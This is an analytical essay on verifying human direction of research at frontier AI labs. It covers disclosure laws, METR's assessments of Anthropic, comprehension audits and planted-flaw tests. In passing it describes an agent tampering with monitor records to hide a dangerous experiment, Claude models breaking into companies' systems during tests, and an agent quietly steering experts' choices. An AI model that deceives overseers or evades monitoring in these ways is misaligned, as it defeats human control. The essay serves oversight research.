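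The objection is much stronger against a power to block training than against a duty to report. But labs could still capture a reporting system by influencing what counts as adequate. SB 813 requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, and it lets auditors accept payment from the labs they assess. It also forbids making that payment depend on the result, and the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's watchdog report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. These safeguards help, but a committee that needs engineers who understand frontier research will probably have to recruit them from frontier labs.

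### Securities law

A company must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, before selling shares to the public in the United States. In its amended S-1 from November 2026, Anthropic discusses how AI is accelerating its research and raises the possibility of requiring human approval for certain decisions.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement misstates an important fact or omits one needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They generally don't have to prove intent to deceive, so honest error is a much weaker defense than it is under SB 53. The potential damages are also larger. If a company sold 100 million shares at $100 and they fell to $80 because the truth came out, it could owe $2 billion.

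An outsider should give a specific statement in an S-1 more weight than the same statement in a blog post, because lawyers will have asked for the evidence behind it. But the statement about human approval is vague. A company that says it may require approval for certain decisions has promised nothing, and its statement would be very hard to disprove.

The law also protects investors rather than the public, so it covers only facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors might be pleased to learn that agents choose the experiments, if that made the research faster and cheaper. Companies can also often stay silent, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that under one of the main antifraud rules, an omission can support a lawsuit only if it makes something else the company said misleading. Companies like Google's parent, Alphabet, already file regular reports to investors,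 but one line of AI research is a small part of such a large business.

### One research line run by agents

Suppose a lab has $10 billion in annual revenue, offices in California and New York, and twenty lines of research. People choose the experiments in nineteen of them, but in the twentieth, which develops training data for the next model, AI agents choose and run every experiment. A manager renews that line's budget every three months after reading a summary written by an agent, and nothing has gone wrong so far.

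| Rule | Would the lab have to tell anyone about the twentieth line? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if its own assessment connects the line with catastrophic risk. It would then tell the state in confidence |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as SB 53, unless the new office adds a reporting rule |
| EU Code of Practice | In general terms, if it signed the Code and sells the model behind the agents in the EU |
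| SB 813 | No |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Same as SB 53, though a verifier might find the line |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, if enacted | Yes, if it signed a testing agreement, NIST asked, and the line helped to build the model under test |
| Securities law, if it sells shares to the public | Only if investors would consider it important, or if silence made another statement misleading |

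In December 2026, the lab could probably withhold the line in the United States. Its staff might sincerely conclude that a project on training data can't foreseeably kill anyone. Under the Whitesides bill, the lab could argue that the manager's quarterly reading was human review.

But if the lab's published framework had promised that people would choose all experiments, the twentieth line would break the framework and so violate SB 53, although the law does not require the lab to report its own breach. If the lab rewrote the framework to allow such lines, and the change was material, it would have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Outsiders could learn about the change from that document, but only because the lab had originally made a specific promise.

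An incident could also lead to disclosure. If an agent tampered with the monitor's records to hide a dangerous experiment, and this materially increased catastrophic risk, the lab would have 15 days to tell California. The state's reporting form must cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but the law doesn't require it to cover who chose the experiment.

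## Independent audits and METR's assessments of Anthropic

An auditor inside the lab could find that twentieth line of research before anything went wrong in it. She could ask for a list of the lab's projects, choose some of them herself, and question the people who run them. She could do this even if the lab didn't consider the line dangerous and its investors didn't care about it. But she would probably need the lab's permission, since California's SB 813 sets up a way to approve auditors but doesn't require labs to hire them.

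Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that permission several times. Their longest published engagement ended in November 2026 with an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. METR called the access unprecedented, so the assessment is a good test of how much an outsider can learn inside a frontier lab. However, it measured the speed of the research and did not examine who directs it.

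### What an audit adds to a self-report

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as a rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. They doubt that publication alone can earn justified trust, because companies have good reasons to keep many details secret, interpreting those details takes expertise, and outsiders are right to be skeptical of companies "checking their own homework".

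The prospect of an audit can make a lab check its own records more carefully. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the lab noticed in August, while assembling material for METR, that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it might not have done so if it hadn't been preparing to show METR the transcripts.

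Audits help less with mistakes that the lab and the auditor share. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. An auditor who fully closed that gap would know everything the lab knew, but would also share its mistakes. If the lab's own AI agents had misled it, interviewing managers wouldn't help, and the auditor would have to read the agents' transcripts, preferably ones the lab hadn't picked.

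### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. The examples in the last column below are hypothetical.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Example for human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mostly the properties of a particular system | The software that asks a person to approve training runs works as the lab describes |
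| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less of the company's word | How the company as a whole handles its risks | Project records and interviews agree that people choose most experiments |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and evidence from the full range of relevant systems and processes | The same, with more confidence | Evidence the auditor gathered across the company supports the same conclusion |
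| AAL-4 | As little as possible | The company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | The lab has no hidden line of research run by agents |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline. They want the companies closest to the frontier to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organizationally feasible, so outsiders can't yet use an audit to establish whether a lab is lying about its research, however much the lab cooperates. Even AAL-4 is about deception by the company, so it might not cover cases where the company's own agents have deceived it.

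METR's November assessment probably belongs between the first two levels. METR saw a lot of non-public information and studied the organization rather than a single model, but it depended on what Anthropic let it see.

Evaluators need time as well as access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they often get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest category in the paper's classification is more than 20 working days. An evaluator can run a set of tests on a model in a few days, but would struggle to learn how a research organization makes its decisions in that time.

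Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to expire once its assumptions no longer hold. They would combine periodic deep audits with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. The share of AI-led work at Anthropic rose so quickly in 2026 that an annual audit of who leads the research could be badly wrong for much of the year.

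AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluators' independence and access, sets "minimum operating conditions", including enough technical access to assess the system characteristics under evaluation. Charnock and colleagues object that this doesn't specify what kind of access each case requires. They distinguish between querying a model, seeing some of its internal workings, and having full access to them. None of these would help much in verifying that humans direct the research, because an auditor could study every number in a model without learning who chose the experiments behind it. For that, she would need project records, transcripts and interviews.

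### The May and October reviews

In its earlier reviews of Anthropic, METR mostly checked documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the lab's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic let METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts.

The review that METR published in May 2026 deals more directly with automated research. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe resulting from the automation of research in any field by Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Claude model. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

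Much of the problem was a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticized its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of questions, and cited its own earlier research suggesting that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. A separate survey by METR (2026) shows how much the wording can matter. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median increase in the value of that work was only 1.4 to 2 times, so a lab could truthfully quote either result.

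Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Suppose a lab asks ten employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and nine say no while one leaves the question blank. A report that all ten said no would be false, and the person who didn't answer might be the one with doubts. The same mistake would hardly matter in a survey of a thousand people.

METR's other main objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A lab can truthfully say that its research isn't fully automated even while people are losing the ability to keep up with it.

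METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Its reasons included its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. An auditor could likewise accept a lab's claim that people direct its research but find that the lab's evidence doesn't support it, so outsiders should ask for both judgments.

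Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. METR published one version of its review for the original text and another for the expected changes, and advised readers to use the first. This was sensible, because readers who saw only the corrected report and a milder review wouldn't have known what the audit had found. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence but didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

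For the next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the lab's August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause one and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

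Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. This review may contain useful criticism, but it can't replace METR's, because Anthropic trained Claude and the assessment is partly about whether Claude can be trusted.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's most ambitious assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 27 person-weeks. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

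*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which also includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. A researcher outside the lab would have had access to hardly any of this. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

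On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Labs call outside assessors who work on such terms embedded evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees had desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, but Anthropic could still require some redactions.

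METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgment. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction matters because METR was unsure how far the result applied to messier work.

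### Why the estimates differ

METR based its main calculation on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's version adds many internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. The acceleration is the ratio of two slopes:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before October 2025}}$$

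METR estimated that progress over the last year was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

The answer depends on which models go into the calculation and what shape of trend the analyst expects:

| Calculation | Recent rate compared with the old rate |
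|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's alternative choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| A one-time jump, followed by a steeper trend | 1.63 times, plus the jump |

Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably think Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models make that explanation much less plausible. This is probably the clearest case of inside access changing the conclusion, since nobody outside the lab could have plotted the internal models.

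METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. The ratio is very sensitive to such errors. For example, if the old rate was really 20 points a year rather than 15, the same recent progress would be an acceleration of only 1.45. The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The second explanation is more flattering to Anthropic, and an outsider can't tell from the published figures which is right.

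The last row of the table comes from an outsider, a LessWrong user who redrew METR's graph with different lines (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). The user found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fitted the data quite well. METR's result is evidence against a jump with no change in slope, but not against a jump combined with a change in slope. The user did the reanalysis alone with a coding agent, which was possible only because METR had published the graph.

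METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the current acceleration, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If the effects add up, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the all-developer estimate of 1.4, the same share would make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

METR's guess of 80% is much less certain than the slopes. METR thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, and in Tadepalli's public calculation AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up. METR saw evidence that Tadepalli didn't, which is a reason to prefer its guess, but the published version omits most of that evidence.

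### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers.

METR couldn't overrule a redaction, but it had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR responded to the redactions by saying that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

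Anthropic's reason is plausible. An estimate of how quickly a lab's algorithms are improving, or of what is limiting that improvement, helps an auditor measure speed but also helps a competitor decide what to work on, so the evidence a lab most wants to remove is often the most informative.

Readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Another evaluator might have weighed the same evidence differently.

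Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR's full case for acceleration is stronger than its public one. That may be true, since METR evidently found the redacted evidence persuasive, but the secrecy itself doesn't make the conclusion more certain. A reader who doubted the public graph should move toward METR's view, though by less than if they could inspect the evidence.

The problem is smaller for a regulator. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, executives and, in some cases, regulators, while publishing a summary or redacted version. Mowshowitz endorses Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could force the lab to hand over what METR saw. Officials would still need someone able to interpret the material.

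### The "factor of 2"

The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this view than before, partly because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D involves compressing two years of progress into one.

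The private version was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, the lab's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of the lab's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

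(The 1.97 is not another version of METR's 1.9, which comes from comparing two periods on the benchmark index. Anthropic's statement, as Benzinga describes it, compares research with AI to the same research without it.)

Both of Anthropic's statements could be true. If a lab's best estimate is 1.9, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is about a 37% chance that the true figure is above two. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would be the lab's best guess, but a reader could easily think it was nearly certain. METR could detect this selective disclosure because it had both versions, while a reader of the public report could not.

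The difference mattered for the lab's own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the lab's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't describing its official finding, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

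Anthropic sets this threshold itself and, according to its August report, has updated it since the previous report. A lab may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more. But a regulator who relied on it would need to know which version applied on which date, and an auditor should check the models against both the old and new versions.

### What METR did not check

METR's estimates of how much a lab's progress has accelerated, and how much of that acceleration AI caused, don't show who chooses the experiments. Suppose two labs both improve their models 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI causes 80% of the acceleration in each. METR's estimates would be identical even if people chose every experiment at the first lab, where agents wrote the code in hours instead of weeks, and agents also chose the experiments at the second.

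One of METR's findings bears on whether humans direct the research. The organization reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had described "signs of life". If that is right, people must still be doing substantial work there. This is better evidence than a statement from Anthropic's managers, because METR could check different employees' accounts against internal data.

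But a contribution can fall short of full autonomy and still leave people with little choice, for instance if they only pick from an agent's list of proposals. The finding also doesn't establish what happens in the less important parts, where agents could be running whole lines of research. The scope of the assessment depended partly on Anthropic. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute. METR has separately tested how well OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their internal agents, but those tests concern how agents' work is reviewed, not who chooses it.

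An auditor with similar access could examine direction more directly. She could take a random sample of 50 recent experiments and trace each one back to whoever proposed it, using the transcripts, messages and notes from before it began. If agents had chosen 5% of all experiments, the chance that at least one would be in her sample is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

If she found none, she could be fairly confident that agents had chosen fewer than about 6% of the experiments. She might still miss a small but important line of research, so she would do better to give experiments that used more compute a higher chance of selection. She would also need to draw the sample from a complete list of experiments. An honest lab might not have one, and a lab that wanted to hide an experiment could leave it off the list.

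Many cases would be hard to classify. For example, a researcher may have mentioned an idea in a meeting, asked an agent to develop it, and accepted a version she wouldn't have thought of. Two auditors should classify some of the same cases independently and publish how often they agree. The lab could let them publish the final count without revealing what the experiments were. An auditor would have to question the people who approved the experiments to find out whether they understood what they were approving, which is the purpose of a comprehension audit.

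### Payment, vetoes and continued access

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free tokens (in effect, free use of AI models), mostly for analyzing data. Free tokens are a much weaker tie than a fee. If they were for Claude, though, METR was also relying on Anthropic's own model to help examine Anthropic's data. On its website, METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in earlier pilot assessments, and says that companies' tokens also support its research and engineering.

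Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and companies to use standard terms, so that a lab can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors. That last concern came up in this assessment, because one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

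A month before Anthropic announced METR's new access, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

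METR's record is some evidence against the worry that it is too friendly with Anthropic to criticize it. METR found fault with Anthropic's survey, disputed the public wording on the factor of 2, and told readers how much the company had redacted. This doesn't rule out a subtler bias in which questions METR asks or how it interprets ambiguous evidence.

The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisors for findings it dislikes, whereas METR's access comes from an agreement with the company. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator in that position might soften a finding to protect its access without outsiders being able to tell.

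A veto is worse than a redaction because it can hide the whole assessment. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the lab's comments. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. If a lab commissioned five reviews under the October terms and blocked the two worst, the public would see three fairly good ones and have no reason to suspect there were others. Labs could reduce this problem by announcing each assessment, with its questions, before it starts. People would then notice a missing report or a dropped question.

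Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A large consulting firm can supply plenty of staff, but they may not recognize an implausible account of a training experiment.

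Independent audits would not require very many people. If each assessment took 27 person-weeks, as METR's did, four a year at each of five labs would take 540 person-weeks, or about a dozen people working full time. A broader audit that traced individual experiments and watched for changes between visits might take several times as many. The auditors would need to understand frontier research while staying independent of the AI companies, which would be difficult because those companies do most of that research and can offer the auditors jobs.

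## Tests of whether human approval rests on understanding

An auditor can trace an experiment to the person who approved it without learning whether that person really made the decision. A manager who signs off on a data filter, for example, may have read only a one-page summary by an AI agent that chose what to include. To find out whether she understood what she approved, someone has to test her, either by asking her to explain it or by seeing how she handles a proposal with a known flaw.

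### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority from real authority in 1997. Formal authority is the right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over it, which goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative, according to the summary in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice to managers.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate have to pick one of several projects, some of which would turn out very badly. Each investigates, and may or may not find out how good the projects are. If the boss finds out, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his own favorite, and she accepts it because their interests overlap enough to make his advice better than a guess. If neither finds out, they do nothing. So if she is informed with probability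 $E$ and he with probability $e$, the share of decisions that he effectively makes is

$$(1 - E) \times e$$

If the subordinate is instead an AI agent that is well informed about 90% of proposals, and the manager has time to investigate half of them, the agent effectively makes 45% of the decisions. If the number of proposals grows until she can investigate only a tenth, the agent's share rises to 81%. Her formal authority hasn't changed, because she can still refuse any proposal.

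The model also explains why a competent manager might approve things she hasn't studied. Doing so is sensible as long as the agent's goals roughly match hers, but labs can't yet confirm that their agents meet this condition. *Behavioural feasible set* adds that a system can gain real authority just by choosing which options managers see and how to present the trade-offs.

### An agent with randomly assigned opinions

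Anthropic ran a trial in 2026 that came close to measuring real authority. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) describes how 50 professionals who specialize in estimating cause and effect analyzed data with a Claude agent. Each acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that had to decide whether to extend a subsidized advisory program to all its farms or end it.

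The analysis involved five choices, each between two defensible options: how to measure productivity (crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs), which statistical comparison to make, which farms to include, how to weight them, and what to recommend (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, and the participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

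On the first four choices, the participants went with the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have matched the coin flip half the time even if they had ignored the agent, so the agent's influence was somewhat smaller than 86% suggests. If the agent settled a share $a$ of the choices and people made the rest for their own reasons, then

$$0.86 = a + \frac{1 - a}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad a = 0.72$$

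This agrees with the trial's own estimate that the agent's lean shifted people's choices by 72 percentage points. By this rough measure, the agent had real authority over nearly three-quarters of the analytical choices, though participants had formal authority over all of them.

Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other side. Experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

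The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. But the options it had been assigned for the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the 86% figure. It suggests that a person who decides only at the end can reach the conclusion the agent's earlier advice led to, even if the agent barely influences that final decision.

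Afterward, the participants remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Staff surveyed about how much AI contributed to a decision would therefore probably understate its contribution.

Usage logs might have the same problem. Anthropic used a classifier to attribute each decision in its coding sessions to Claude or the user. The classifier credited users with about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. If an agent persuades a user that it should measure yield per hectare, and she then tells it to do so, the classifier could credit her with the decision.

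The trial had only one task, with synthetic data. The participants were new to agriculture, and nearly a third had two years of experience or less. Senior researchers working on their own subject might defer less. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. The agent had instructions to take sides, which a lab's research agents normally wouldn't have. But an agent without those instructions wasn't neutral either, since it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If most researchers at a lab rely on one model, its tendencies could push many projects in the same direction without anyone intending it.

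### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent examiners, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

The auditors first choose contributions to examine. A contribution is a meaningful unit of work, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, and may consist of hundreds of code changes. The auditors pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team's output tripling while its reviewers write fewer comments. They then study the code, results and decision records without telling the team.

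Once the auditors are ready, they notify the team and schedule a meeting soon enough that nobody has time to learn what they don't already know. The team proposes who will attend, and the auditors can add others who worked on the contribution. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes. Contributors can use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or produce answers. They must disclose any answer they learned only after finishing the work.

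How much they have to understand depends on the topic:

| Topic | What the contributors have to show |
|---|---|
| Architecture and design, how the software behaves, the process they followed | Deep understanding |
| Key findings, analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate diligence |
| The model's internals and the root causes of its behavior | No more than the industry as a whole understands |

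The team would have to know what the data filter removed, including the examples in which the model admits it can't solve a problem. They would also have to know how they measured the three-point gain in mathematics. They wouldn't have to explain what inside the model makes it bluff.

The auditors then give the group a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The group passes if, for each question, at least one person can answer adequately. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for fixing the gaps, if they are in less critical areas or were left by a departed colleague. The group fails if it has even one critical gap.

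Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional team whose software trains many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one for other teams to use. The team explains the design well, but then an auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early. The team lead says the software excludes it. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore have beaten finished ones, and nobody present knows whether this has happened. The team fails the test, even though people had reviewed every code change.

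In a second fictional case, an engineer reran an evaluation after a strange result and reported only the second run. She can't justify excluding the first run, but she passes the audit with recommendations because she understands what she did and what she left unexplained. So a lab could pass every audit and still do poor research.

The team can ask for corrections to a draft of the report. If it still disagrees, it can appeal to a review board, which should rely mainly on the original meeting so that appealing doesn't give the team extra time to study. Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

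After a failure, the lab has to pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the gap in its understanding. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the lab has to withdraw the affected releases. Not showing up within the allowed time also puts the contribution on hold. None of this should affect anyone's performance review, because people who fear punishment would have more reason to hide what they don't know.

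These rules test whether a group understands a system, but the claim is that the person who approves the system understands it. Five contributors could each understand a fifth of a system while the manager who approved its release understood none of it. Auditors who want to check that claim should require the manager to attend the test.

A comprehension audit might also miss what happened in Anthropic's trial. Those participants could remember their choices and give reasons for them, so many would probably have passed. An auditor would have to compare their reasons with the transcripts to discover the agent's influence. Understanding alone isn't enough for control. Data & Society (2026) concluded from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that effective oversight of agents requires knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, meaningful control and timely intervention.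 An oral examination mostly tests knowledge of the system.

### A pilot that nobody has run

No lab has tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature. They propose a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits and two full-time external auditors. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the lab's, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. Most of the lab's share would be 22 meetings of 90 minutes with four people each, or 132 hours. The lab would review the findings but wouldn't have to pause anything.

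One condition for the pilot's success is that two auditors, grading separately, agree on at least 90% of their ratings. But if the auditors found no gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the examination was too easy. To help them find out, the lab could have some people take an examination on work they had no part in, without telling the auditors who had built what. If those people passed too, a pass would be weak evidence of understanding.

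Some evidence suggests that a test of understanding can detect the effects of relying on AI. In an earlier trial at Anthropic, 52 software engineers learned a new programming library with or without AI help, then took a quiz on it. According to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, the engineers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The quiz covered an unfamiliar tool, though, and an experienced researcher explaining her own project might do better.

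### What 30 audits can show

If nobody responsible understands 10% of a lab's contributions, the chance that 29 random audits find at least one of these is

$$1 - 0.9^{29} \approx 95\%$$

The 22 audits in the proposed pilot would have about a 90% chance. This makes random audits a decent way to find out that a lab has a serious problem. They are much less useful for showing that it doesn't have one:

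| Contributions that nobody responsible understands | Chance that 30 random audits all result in a pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 0.1% |

After 30 passes in a row, an outsider could say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate was below about 9.5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require 299 passes in a row. At the pilot's pace of two audits a week, this would take almost three years, and by then the lab would probably be doing its research quite differently.

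These figures also assume that auditors recognize every case in which understanding is missing. If well-prepared teams fooled them in half of those cases, 29 audits would have only a 77% chance of detecting a problem affecting 10% of cases, and 30 passes would be compatible with a true share of 19%.

Auditors should spread the random audits across the whole lab rather than concentrate them in a few teams. If all the poorly understood work came from one of ten teams, auditors who chose three teams at random would have a 30% chance of including that team, however many contributions they examined in each. They should also report the random audits separately from those prompted by warning signs, where failures will presumably be more common.

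### Planted flaws in airports and laboratories

A seeded-flaw test shows which errors reviewers catch during ordinary work, whereas an examination tests what they can explain in a meeting. The tester plants errors in work that reaches reviewers through the usual channel, keeps a confidential list of them, and removes each one before anybody uses the work. Reviewers should also receive some work without planted errors, because otherwise someone who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

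Airports have tested their baggage screeners for decades with software known as threat image projection. It inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Supervisors can use the results to calculate each screener's detection rate.

Governments also send undercover testers through airport checkpoints. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2000 that screeners had missed 13% of test objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The tests may have differed in difficulty, so the results aren't directly comparable. An airport's records would have shown only that its staff had screened these testers like anyone else.

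Planting too many flaws can make reviewers look better than they are. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find targets in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. If a lab planted flaws in half of the code changes in a test, its reviewers would probably catch a much larger share of them than they would in their usual work. Keeping flaws rare makes the test more realistic but slower. At one planted flaw per hundred changes, reviewers would have to check 6,000 changes to be tested on 60 flaws.

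Medical laboratories in the United States have to analyze samples whose contents the organizers of the check already know, and staff normally know which samples these are. Each laboratory typically analyzes five such samples three times a year for each regulated test. The usual passing score is 80%, and a laboratory that fails repeatedly may have to stop offering that test.

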